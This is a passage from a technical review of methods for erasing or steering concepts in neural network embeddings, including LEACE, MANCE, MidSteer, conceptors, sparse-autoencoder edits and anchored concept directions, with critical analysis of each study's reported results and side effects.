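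If the concept to spare has labels, a method called SPLINCE can preserve the covariance with it while removing the covariance with the target. In the hospital example, this gives (0.94r, 1.56r). The second number now covaries with illness as strongly as x₂ did, which could help later layers trained on a signal of that size. But both numbers are still multiples of r, so SPLINCE enlarges the surviving signal without recovering any information that LEACE lost.

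### LEACE in real networks

In the biographies, removing gender lowered accuracy at predicting a person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the difference rose again to 0.158. The classifier could evidently still use patterns related to gender, even though a linear probe could no longer learn gender itself.

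A harder test removed parts of speech from every layer of a language model. An edit at one layer changes the embeddings at all later ones, so the researchers fitted LEACE at the first layer, applied it, passed the edited embeddings on, and fitted it again at the next. They compared it with SAL (spectral attribute removal), an ordinary projection that meets the same condition without adjusting for correlations. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text:

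| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE and SAL both remove all the covariance with parts of speech, so SAL's extra error probably comes from damage to other information. Someone who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

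The error with LEACE may be an overestimate too. After the edits, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model that uses only word frequencies. Losing the distinction between nouns and verbs shouldn't make predictions worse than ignoring context entirely, so the repeated edits probably produced embeddings that the later layers couldn't process. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it removed the same number of directions but didn't match how far the embeddings moved.

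### MANCE and the manifold constraint hypothesis

LEACE minimises the size of an edit, but even a small edit can produce an unnatural embedding. Avitan and colleagues propose the manifold constraint hypothesis, which predicts that among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay within the region of natural embeddings (the manifold) preserve other concepts better. If this is right, a method that keeps its edits on the manifold can protect other concepts without anyone having to list or label them.

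Their method, MANCE, estimates the region separately around each embedding. It finds the nearest natural embeddings and the main directions in which they vary. It then trains a nonlinear probe for the target and calculates the direction in which a small step changes the probe's output fastest. MANCE keeps only the part of this direction that lies along the natural variation, gives more weight to the directions that vary most, and scales the result to a unit vector u. The edit is

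h′ = h − λ(h·u)u.

MANCE sets the step size λ separately for each embedding, so that no step is longer than 10% of the embedding's average distance to its neighbours. It repeats this for 60 rounds, so an embedding can still move several times the distance to its neighbours in total. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes two directions in which the groups' variances differ.

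Avitan and colleagues tested the methods on 13 language models and three concepts, namely gender, safety and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). For each concept they also chose a control, such as a person's profession when the target was gender. They let each method lower the control's accuracy by at most a fixed amount and measured how far a new nonlinear probe for the target still exceeded the most common guess. With a limit of 3 percentage points, the results for the 39 combinations were:

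| Method | Combinations within the limit | Remaining accuracy above guessing | Combinations within 0.5 points of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 | 18.6 points | 5 |
| INLP | 39 | 13.8 points | 7 |
| Obliviator | 13 or 39 | 4.0 points | 13 |
| MANCE++ without the constraint | 30 | 9.8 points | 11 |
| MANCE++ | 37 | 0.0 points | 32 |

Obliviator is a nonlinear method from 2025, and its paper gives both coverage figures. LEACE and INLP do badly because they target only linear probes.

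MANCE++ also did clearly better on images of faces, where the researchers removed 40 attributes, such as being male, and checked the five most correlated with each. MANCE++ stayed within a limit of 3 points for 34 attributes, and Obliviator did so for 15. With a limit of 1 point, the numbers were 19 and 2.

The comparison without the constraint is meant to test the hypothesis, but it removes both the restriction to natural directions and the limit on step length. The unconstrained version uses λ = 29.31, the average value in MANCE++, for every embedding, so a component of 0.1 along u becomes 0.1 − 2.93 = −2.83. MANCE++ reduces λ whenever a step would be too long. The unconstrained version may therefore do more damage because it moves some embeddings much too far. A fairer test would remove only the restriction on direction and keep the same limit on length.

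The remaining accuracy of 0.0 may also be too low. The researchers selected each method's best round on the same test examples they used to report results, which favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has only one. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% on their 2,400 test examples is about 1 point, so choosing the best of 60 rounds can move the reported accuracy closer to chance level.

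The gender results are the most surprising. When profession accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 5 points, a new probe for gender did no better than guessing in 12 of the 13 models. But gender and profession are correlated, so a probe that can recognise nurses should be able to predict that most of them are women. The limit from the hospital example may allow this result if profession accuracy was well below 100% from the start. The probe may also have missed some remaining gender information, since it had 128 hidden units and trained for 200 steps, compared with 512 units and 800 steps for the probes within MANCE. Testing the edited embeddings with larger probes would help settle this.

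### MidSteer

Ordinary projection is sometimes good enough. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that projecting out the difference in means is the same as LEACE if the embeddings average zero, have equal variance in all directions and are uncorrelated, because whitening then changes nothing. Real embeddings rarely meet these conditions, and in the hospital example the correlation of 0.6 is enough to make the two methods differ.

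MidSteer extends LEACE from removing a concept to replacing it. It finds the smallest affine edit after which the embedding covaries with the source concept as it used to covary with the replacement. For one pair of concepts, the formula becomes

h′ = h + (s₂ − s₁)·[q₁·(h − μ)]/(q₁·s₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the covariances of the embedding with the source and the replacement, and q₁ = Σ⁻¹s₁ is the probe for the source. If the replacement never occurs in the data, s₂ is zero and the formula is LEACE. For pure removal, MidSteer therefore adds nothing to LEACE.

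The main experiments test replacement. In one of them, the researchers turned horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator. They compared MidSteer with a plain reflection, h − 2(h·v)v, and with a version of LEACE that reverses the covariance instead of removing it:

| Prompts and measure | Unedited | Reflection | Reversed LEACE | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse: similarity to "motorcycle" | 49.1 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
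| Motorcycle: similarity to "motorcycle" | 70.7 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
| Cow: change in the images | – | 42.7 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
| Legislator: change in the images | – | 24.6 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

All three methods replaced the horses, but only MidSteer left the motorcycles unchanged, while the other two turned the motorcycles into horses. Accounting for correlations protected cows, which resemble horses, but gave no advantage for legislators.

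MidSteer can't avoid such a swap if every example belongs to one of the two concepts. For example, if every patient is either older or younger, s₂ = −s₁ and the formula becomes the reversed LEACE, which turns younger patients into older ones as well as older patients into younger ones.

In a test that replaced violence with peace, MidSteer lowered a violence score from 99.6 to 6.0 at the highest strength in the main comparison, while the reflection lowered it to 20.8. MidSteer also changed the images more, with a distance of 134.6 from the originals compared with 122.2, although Gaintseva and colleagues describe its distortions as smaller. A comparison at similar levels of suppression supports their description, since MidSteer at a lower strength reduced the score to 12.5 with a distance of only 101.5. These settings used three to five times the strength for which the proof of least change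 holds, so the advantage is an experimental result that the theory does not guarantee.

### Conceptors

Conceptors are soft projections, which shrink each direction by its own factor instead of removing it or leaving it alone. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, compute one from about 200 sentences that express a concept or its opposite, such as positive and negative sentiment. If R is the average of hhᵀ over these sentences, the conceptor is

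C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

C gives a direction in which R has strength σ the weight σ/(σ + α⁻²). With α = 1, strengths of 9 and 0.11 give weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying an embedding by C therefore keeps mainly the directions that are strong in the sentences. Multiplying it by I − C, the NOT operation, suppresses those directions.

Conceptors can also be combined. The operation AND keeps directions that have a high weight in both of two conceptors, and is computed as (C_A⁻¹ + C_B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹. Replacing C_B with I − C_B gives AND-NOT, which keeps concept A while suppressing concept B. If both conceptors have the same main directions, the weights behave like this:

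| Direction | Weight in A | Weight in B | NOT B | A AND-NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Shared by A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Mainly B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

AND-NOT can't keep the shared directions either, and it suppresses everything that belongs to neither concept, which NOT preserves. A doctor who used AND-NOT to remove age while sparing illness would lose most of what the embedding holds about sex, medication and anything else outside the illness conceptor.

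Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND-NOT on a small Gemma 2 model, using 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. Each question had one answer for both concepts, one for each concept alone, and a neutral one. When they kept abortion and suppressed LGBTQ rights, the probability of the abortion-only answer rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and that of the LGBTQ-only answer fell from 0.31 to 0.22. When they kept sentiment and suppressed politics, the sentiment-only answer rose from 0.27 to 0.33 and the neutral answer fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but the politics-only answer hardly changed. Both results are for the best setting, so typical results may be weaker.

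A conceptor may also cover much more than its concept. With α = 10, the weights of the sentiment conceptor in this model added up to 196.4, out of a maximum of 200 for 200 sentences, so almost every direction spanned by the sentences had a weight near 1. NOT would suppress all of these directions, including those for grammar and topic, whereas LEACE would remove only one direction. Smaller values of α make the conceptor narrower, but its weights still depend on how strong a direction is, not on whether it distinguishes positive from negative sentences.

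Conceptors seem to do less damage when they strengthen a concept. A version that blends the original embedding with the projected one produced overlong, repetitive text in 13% of settings, compared with 30% for a difference-in-means method and 58% for adding the average embedding of the training sentences. A version that replaces the embedding entirely usually steered better but produced such text in 38% of settings.

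### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they guarantee, how much computation they need and what information they require in advance. The running times for INLP, LEACE and MANCE++ come from one test in which Avitan and colleagues removed gender from the embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Guarantee for the target | Cost | Unlabelled information | Labels for concepts to spare |
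|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | None after a fixed number of rounds | 287 seconds | May lose hundreds of dimensions | Not needed |
| RLACE | None if the optimisation stops early | About 100 times that of LEACE | Small edit in the BERT test | Not needed |
| LEACE | No linear probe can learn it with a convex loss | 4 seconds | Smallest average change of any affine edit | Not needed |
| SPLINCE | Same as LEACE | One matrix to apply | Can change more than with LEACE | Needed |
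| MANCE++ | None, tested with new probes | 475 seconds, and a search for neighbours for each new input | Protected if the manifold hypothesis holds | Not needed |
| MidSteer | Same as LEACE for removal | One matrix to apply | Smallest average change for the chosen replacement | Not needed, but the replacement needs labels |
| Conceptors | None | Under 30 seconds | NOT may suppress much of it, and AND-NOT suppresses more | Examples needed for AND-NOT |

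The guarantees for LEACE and MidSteer hold exactly only for the data used to calculate the means and covariances. With few patients and long embeddings, these estimates are noisy, and a probe may still detect the concept in new patients. Estimating Σ doesn't require labels, so a hospital can use all its recordings for Σ and only the labelled ones for the difference in means. Gaintseva and colleagues similarly used 50,000 examples for Σ and 1,000 for the concepts.

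A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on age could reasonably start with LEACE on an age-balanced sample, because it is fast and doesn't require a complete list of things to protect. If a nonlinear probe can still detect age and the diagnosis still changes with age, MANCE++ may be worth the extra time.

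## Can a concept be given a place of its own in the embedding?

Selective removal would be easier if the target concept shared no directions or features with other concepts. Researchers have tried to achieve this either by separating concepts after training, usually with a sparse autoencoder, or by reserving a direction for a concept during training.

### Features that detect one concept but change several

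In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing an SAE feature that responds to only one concept changes only that concept. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar, so they knew four properties of each one: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several types of SAE on 382,459 of these sentences, using embeddings from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

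Most of the features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the full set of features. But each concept was spread over several features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. Suppressing only the best feature for a concept would therefore probably leave much of the concept in the embedding.

To test steering, the researchers found the feature that correlated best with each value, such as "past tense" or "science". They set it to five times the highest score it had reached in training and used probes at the model's last layer to measure how far the log-odds of every value moved. If S_ij is the size of the change in value j when they steered the feature for value i, then

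selectivity of feature i = S_ii / Σ S_ij  and  independence of value i = S_ii / Σ S_ji.

Both sums run only over values j that belong to other concepts, because steering towards science should make news, a value of the same concept, less likely. Suppose steering the science feature changes science by 4, past tense by 1, passive voice by 1 and positive sentiment by 2. The selectivity is then 4/(1 + 1 + 2) = 1. If steering the features for those last three values changes science by 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the independence of science is 4/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 2.

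These are the average scores when science and positive sentiment were only weakly correlated in the SAEs' training data:

| Type of SAE | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the off-target changes add up to four times the change in the target. But that total covers several values. The four concepts have 11 values between them, so if the sums include them all, each sum has seven to nine terms. A feature that changed every value equally would then score between 0.11 and 0.14, and at 0.25 the average off-target value would move about half as far as the target. Even the most selective feature in these tests scored only 1.01, so its off-target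 changes added up to about as much as the change in its target.

Mueller and colleagues ruled out interference between features as an explanation for unselective steering. When they steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with R² values of 0.98 to 1.00. Features can be unselective even when their effects add. Suppose feature A raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while feature B raises science by 0.5 and positive sentiment by 3. Steering both raises science by 2.5 and positive sentiment by 4, but each feature still changes both concepts. The overlap formula from section two predicts the same behaviour, since each feature's direction contributes separately to every probe that isn't perpendicular to it.

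Correlations in the SAE's training data don't seem to be the main cause either. Raising the correlation between science and positive sentiment from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six combinations of SAE and model.

The test is harsh, because the later layers never receive a feature at five times its maximum during training. Some of the off-target changes may therefore come from the strength of the edit rather than from entanglement. Suppression could be more selective, since most SAE features are inactive most of the time, which makes zero an ordinary value for them. Mueller and colleagues may also have often steered the wrong feature, because the feature that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output.

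### Suppressing only the values that indicate the concept

A feature that responds to several concepts may still take different values for each. Suppose a feature is usually around 8 for business news and around 2 for sports news. Setting it to zero removes information about both topics, but lowering only the high values mostly affects business. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, developed a measure of this separation and a suppression method that uses it.

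Their measure compares the distribution of a feature's values for each of k concepts:

separability = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k].

Here fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of all k distributions, and H is the entropy in bits. The separability is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a feature is high for 90% of business stories and 10% of sports stories, and low for the rest. M is then evenly split and has an entropy of 1 bit, each topic's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the separability is √(1 − 0.47) = 0.73.

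In Gemma 2 2B, the numbers in the original embedding had an average separability of 0.31 to 0.41, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.45 to 0.71 for the features of an SAE with about 65,000 entries. Part of this improvement may be an artefact, because any feature that is active for only one concept gets a score of 1. SAE features are rarely active, and one that was active for only one text would count as perfectly separated.

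To suppress concept i, the researchers look at each value x and compute the probability that it came from a text about that concept, assuming that all k concepts are equally common. They then shrink the value by that proportion:

π(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σ f_m(x)  and  x′ = (1 − π(x))·x.

Suppose the target is business, one of four topics. If the density at a value of 8 is 0.30 for business and 0.10 in total for the other three topics, π is 0.75 and the value falls to 2. If the density at a value of 2 is 0.02 for business and 0.38 in total for the others, π is 0.05 and the value falls only to 1.9. Values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's average stay unchanged, because the density estimates are unreliable there.

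The formula shrinks even values that carry no information about the topic. If a value is equally likely for all four topics, π is 0.25 and the value shrinks by a quarter. With only two topics, it would shrink by half.

Fereidouni and colleagues scored each edit by how much more the model's accuracy fell on the target concept than on the others, and did the same for its confidence. They compared editing SAE features with editing the numbers in the original embedding. With their own method, SAE features scored better in 38 of 40 comparisons. With AURA, an older method that weakens each feature according to how well it detects the target, SAE features did so in all 40. But when the researchers switched off the most active features for a concept, SAE features scored better in only 19, about half. The SAE's separation evidently helps only when an edit doesn't treat every relevant feature as belonging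 entirely to the target.

The value-by-value calculation is less clearly responsible. AURA shrinks all values of a feature by the same factor, and it benefited from the SAE at least as consistently. The new method's main advantage was that it raised the model's general prediction error less than the alternatives did. The off-target concepts were also limited to other members of the same list, such as other news topics. An edit that removes business and spares sports might still damage sentiment.

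### Using an SAE to find the concept but not to edit it

If SAE features are better at detecting concepts than at steering them, one could use them only for detection. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested this with four existing SAE methods in image generators, which compute an embedding for each patch of the image. Two of the methods, SAeUron and SAEmnesia, find the features for an object such as a horse and multiply them by a negative number wherever they are active. The other two move the embedding along the object's feature direction.

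An SAE feature can't normally be negative, so the first two methods decode combinations that no image produces. At typical settings, 45% to 100% of the edited embeddings, depending on the method, had lengths outside the original range. The original lengths were around 100, and some edited ones reached 1,000. The resulting images often contained grey blobs and other artefacts, while weaker edits left the horses visible.

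The alternative is to overwrite every patch where the SAE detects a horse with the embedding of a randomly chosen patch of the same image where it detects none. Every inserted embedding is therefore one the generator has just produced. The method also overwrites the patches next to a detected one. With SAeUron's SAE, a classifier failed to recognise the target in 85% of images when the method overwrote these neighbours, but in only 49% when it didn't.

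These are the results for erasing objects:

| SAE and edit | Target not recognised | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, steering | 87% | 86% | 74% | 57% |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85% | 81% | 87% | 16% |
| SAEmnesia, steering | 95% | 91% | 88% | 50% |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91% | 92% | 98% | 16% |
| G-SAE, steering | 78% | 96% | 96% | 43% |
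| G-SAE, replacement | 94% | 96% | 96% | 23% |
| SDXL Turbo, steering | 14% | 86% | – | 61% |
| SDXL Turbo, replacement | 14% | 86% | – | 8% |

With the first two SAEs, replacement removed slightly less of the target but did much less damage to the rest of the image. With G-SAE, it did less damage and removed more of the target. With SDXL Turbo, the images looked clean but the object was still recognisable in 86% of them, so that result is not a success.

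Another model checked the images for artefacts and detected them in 1 to 2% of unedited images. It probably underestimated the difference between the methods. In a sample of 150 images, the majority of 18 human judges saw artefacts in 91% of the images steered by SAEmnesia and 10% of those with replaced patches, while the model detected them in 40% and 14%. But replacement didn't help with every object. With SAeUron's SAE, artefacts were almost as common as before for dogs and exactly as common for humans.

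The first column counts an image too damaged to recognise as a successful erasure, which favours steering. Neither method removed the object reliably when the researchers optimised prompts to bring it back. With SAEmnesia, the share of images in which the target was unrecognisable fell from 98% to 58% for steering and from 91% to 56% for replacement. With SAeUron's SAE, replacement was less robust than steering.

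Cassano and colleagues advise against steering with SAEs, but their evidence mainly concerns strong edits. It doesn't rule out milder ones, such as clamping features to their averages over recordings without the concept. Their replacement method needs part of the input to be free of the concept. A hospital could try it on epileptiform discharges by overwriting the affected seconds of a brain recording with unaffected seconds from the same patient. It couldn't remove age this way, because the patient is the same age throughout the recording.

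### Reserving a direction during training

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose the concept direction before training and then train the network to use it. Their networks are tiny autoencoders that turn a colour's red, green and blue values into an embedding of four or five numbers, then reconstruct the colour from it. Each embedding ẑ is rescaled to length 1, so only its direction matters. The direction reserved for red is v = (1, 0, 0, 0).

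Training minimises a weighted sum of several terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Which examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Squared difference between the colour and its reconstruction | All |
| Separation | (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰, averaged over pairs of embeddings | All |
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ·v | Those with the label "red" |
| Subspace | Sum of the squares of the numbers outside the first two dimensions | Those with the label "vibrant" |

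The separation term keeps embeddings from crowding together, but its high exponent means it hardly affects pairs that are merely similar. A dot product of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.37, while one of 0.90 gives less than 0.0001. The anchor term pulls red towards the reserved direction, and the subspace term places vivid colours in a plane, where they form a colour wheel. The subspace term is optional, and suppressing red was also selective in a model without that term.

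Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples, or less than 0.1%, had the label "red". But the examples were repeated draws from only 512 colours. Each colour came up about 188 times, and pure red had its label about 15 of those times (8%). A network that sees each example only once might need more labels.

To suppress red, Fraser and Wielopolski project the reserved direction out of the embedding. To remove red permanently, they set to zero all the weights that write to or read from the first dimension. These are the increases in reconstruction error, which started at zero for every colour listed:

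| Colour | Suppress red | Delete the dimension | Delete it after keeping other colours out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, always outputting middle grey for pure red would give an error of 0.25, and outputting a random colour would give 0.33 on average. The network can therefore no longer reproduce red in any of the three cases.

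### Why deleting red also damages cyan

Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network stored it at the opposite end of red's dimension, near (−1, 0, 0, 0). The anchor term determines where red goes but doesn't stop the network from placing other colours on the negative side, so deleting the dimension removes both the red and cyan ends.

Rescaling to length 1 makes the damage worse. Suppose cyan's embedding is (−0.995, 0.06, 0.08, 0). Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 0.06, 0.08, 0), which has length 0.1. Rescaling multiplies this by ten, giving (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), and the network reconstructs an unrelated colour. A colour whose first number is already zero doesn't change.

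An ordinary projection should damage cyan too, because it removes the component along v whatever its sign. The formula in the main text is an ordinary projection, but the more general version in the appendix acts only if ẑ·v is positive. The networks were probably edited with this one-sided version, which would explain why suppression left cyan intact.

For permanent removal, Fraser and Wielopolski had to keep other colours out of the dimension. They added a fifth dimension and two more penalties, one on the square of the first number and one on any alignment with −v. Both apply to every example, including red, so they conflict with the anchor term. The researchers therefore changed the weights during training; they couldn't find fixed weights that worked well. A strong penalty first cleared the dimension, then the anchor term moved red into it, and by halfway through training the penalty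 on the dimension had dropped almost to zero.

The researchers trained 60 networks of each design, kept those with the best trade-offs between several measures, and chose the most selective of these for the table. They measured selectivity by R², the share of the variation in error that a colour's similarity to red explains. For suppression, the average over all 60 runs was 0.95 and the chosen model scored 0.99. For permanent removal after isolating red, the average was 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the chosen model scored 0.98. A typical run of the isolated design would therefore be noticeably less selective than the one in the table.

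The table also omits red's closest neighbours. According to the paper, the error after suppression is proportional to the square of a colour's similarity to red. Orange lies 30 degrees from red on the colour wheel, which gives it a similarity of 2/3 and a predicted error of (2/3)² × 0.28, or about 0.12. This counts as off-target damage if the user doesn't consider orange a kind of red.

The approach also works for a concept that occupies more than one dimension. When the researchers confined vivid colours to a plane and deleted both dimensions, the errors for red, lime, cyan and purple rose by 0.16 to 0.33, while black, grey and white were unaffected.

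Deleting a dimension may still leave traces of the concept. In the cyan example, the embedding has a length of only 0.1 before rescaling. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that someone with access to these lengths could tell which inputs the edit had affected.

### Why colours are an easy case

The anchor term is smallest when ẑ = v. Since the embedding has length 1, all its other numbers must then be zero. This is fine for pure red, which has no other properties to store. But if we anchored age the same way, every older patient would be pulled towards the same embedding, and the network would no longer distinguish older, healthy patients from older, ill ones.

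A penalty that required only partial alignment could avoid this. If the first number were 0.6 for every older patient, the rest of the embedding would still have a length of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, which leaves plenty of room for illness. But the network could also store a second copy of age in the remaining dimensions, and deleting the first number would leave that copy intact. In the colour experiment, the unit length leaves no room for a second copy of pure red. A larger network would need a separate penalty for information about age outside its reserved dimension.

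Such a penalty would be subject to the limit described in the previous section. If most older patients are ill, an embedding that preserves illness also contains some information about age. Reserving a dimension can keep the network from mixing the two concepts unnecessarily, but it can't make them statistically independent.

Fraser and Wielopolski raise two further problems for language models. Information can bypass an anchored layer through the connections that carry embeddings past it, and the penalties for many anchored concepts may conflict. They suggest testing the method next on networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

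### A language model with built-in concept directions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea on a much larger scale in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns a separate direction for each of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, and the researchers don't choose these directions in advance. They needed far more labels than the colour experiment did, so they trained an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text.

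Just before the final output step, the model splits each embedding h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + û + ε.

Each Kᵢ is the direction of a labelled concept, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly that concept is present. The second part, û, is a similar sum over concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of contributions from these parts. Training rewards the model for predicting text and recognising the labelled concepts, and penalises covariance between the labelled part and û.

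The drawbacks of this design seem modest. The extra components account for about 4% of the parameters at this size. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

To test whether the approach scales, the researchers trained smaller versions with amounts of computation spanning three orders of magnitude. Versions trained with more computation recognised the labelled concepts better, kept them more separate from û, and produced more of their output through the concepts. In Steerling-8B, the two concept parts together accounted for 88% of the size of the output scores. The remaining 12% came from ε. A suppressed concept could survive there, as it can in the reconstruction error of an SAE.

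The evidence on separation is more mixed. The covariance between the labelled part and û rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's initial training, after the model had begun to rely more on its own concept predictions and less on the correct labels. The final model's covariance loss was 1.55, which fell between two forecasts. Madsen and colleagues describe this as better than expected because a forecast based only on total computation was 2.16. A second forecast, which also used model size and the amount of text and fitted the smaller models better, was 0.62.

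This loss also doesn't measure overlap between individual labelled concepts, which matters most for selective suppression. It compares the labelled concepts as a group with the unlabelled ones as a group, so it can be low even if two labelled concepts have almost the same direction. Some overlap is inevitable, because the size of the concept components implies an embedding of at most about 5,000 dimensions, too few for 33,000 directions to all be perpendicular. Madsen and colleagues argue that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned direction, but two learned directions can still be nearly the same.

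### A gate against promoting opposite words

Suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B can cause a problem similar to the one with cyan. Subtracting the concept with strength s changes each word's score by −s·a, where a is the word's alignment with the concept direction, so the score rises if a is negative. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, they promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore subtract s·ReLU(a), which is zero when a is negative.

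With s = 2 and some invented scores, the difference looks like this:

| Word | Original score | Alignment a | After plain subtraction | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tree | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| problem | 3 | −1.5 | 6 | 3 |

Plain subtraction makes "problem" the most likely of the three words. With the gate, "tree" and "problem" keep their original scores, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

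The gate solves only part of the selectivity problem. It protects words that point away from the target but not words the target shares with another concept. For example, suppressing the concept of publishing would also make "journal" less likely in a story about someone's diary. The full procedure also pushes the embedding away from the concept at several layers. This step has no gate, so it can still promote opposite words.

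A built-in direction doesn't guarantee reliable steering either. After the initial training, Madsen and colleagues tried to strengthen 72 randomly chosen concepts, and another language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average rating for the concept's presence from 0.03 to 1.07 but lowered the rating for text quality from 1.11 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The researchers think this happened because the model had never received an artificially added concept during training. In the next stage, they therefore added concept directions to embeddings and trained the model to respond to them, using about 400 million tokens with labels for individual words.

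## How much else changes when a language model is steered?

Researchers can test for side effects much more broadly in language models than with brain recordings, because a language model can answer questions on almost any subject and another model can grade the answers. AxBench, the benchmark from section one, checked only relevance to the instruction and fluency. SteeringControl, which Siu and colleagues released in 2025 and later renamed SteeringSafety, measures how steering affects nine areas of safety-related behaviour. Two larger studies followed in 2026.

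### Eleven side effects and a composite score

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. Most of the methods edit embeddings, but the researchers also included prompting and retraining. Each method tried to bring concepts from a list of 500 into the answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated the presence of the concept from 0 to 2. The researchers also recorded eleven side effects:

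| Area | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Writing | Fluency, relevance to the instruction, compliance with instructions that a program can check |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Language understanding, exam questions (the MMLU test), easy mathematics problems |
| Reliability | Truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones |

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven metrics into a composite score. They calculate how much worse each metric became and divide by its range, then average this loss over the concepts and then over the metrics, with equal weights. Suppose fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its scale from 0 to 2, and MMLU accuracy falls from 0.57 to 0.52. The losses are 0.20 and 0.05, so if nothing else changes, the composite score is 0.25/11, or about 0.02. An improvement counts as a negative loss, so it can offset losses elsewhere.

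One of the strongest methods was A-PSR, which trains a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength at each token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite scores of 0.11 and 0.12. For a score of 0.11, the eleven losses add up to about 1.2. In a related test on the smaller model, relevance and fluency together accounted for less than 0.3 of that total, so the other nine metrics must have lost about 0.1 each on average. AxBench would not have detected that damage.

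No steering method on either model both expressed the concept more strongly than prompting and had a lower composite score. A-PSR did express the concept more strongly, so the choice between it and prompting depends on how much damage a user will accept for a stronger effect.

The result hardly depends on weighting the metrics equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and prompting remained undominated in 99.8% of them for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one. When they drew weights that favoured only a few metrics, those shares fell to 89% and 92%.

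The format of the tests may favour prompting. For five of the eleven metrics, the researchers only compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, so the model had no chance to mention the concept. A prompted model can ignore the request in such cases, whereas a steering vector changes the embedding anyway. This is a real advantage of prompting, but the composite score may understate prompting's side effects on longer answers.

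### Larger side effects in other languages

Yang and colleagues also tested the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They kept each method at the strength that gave the best average of the AxBench scores in English. These are some of the results, on the original scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
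|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA (small trained change to the weights) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (a network that generates the vector) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
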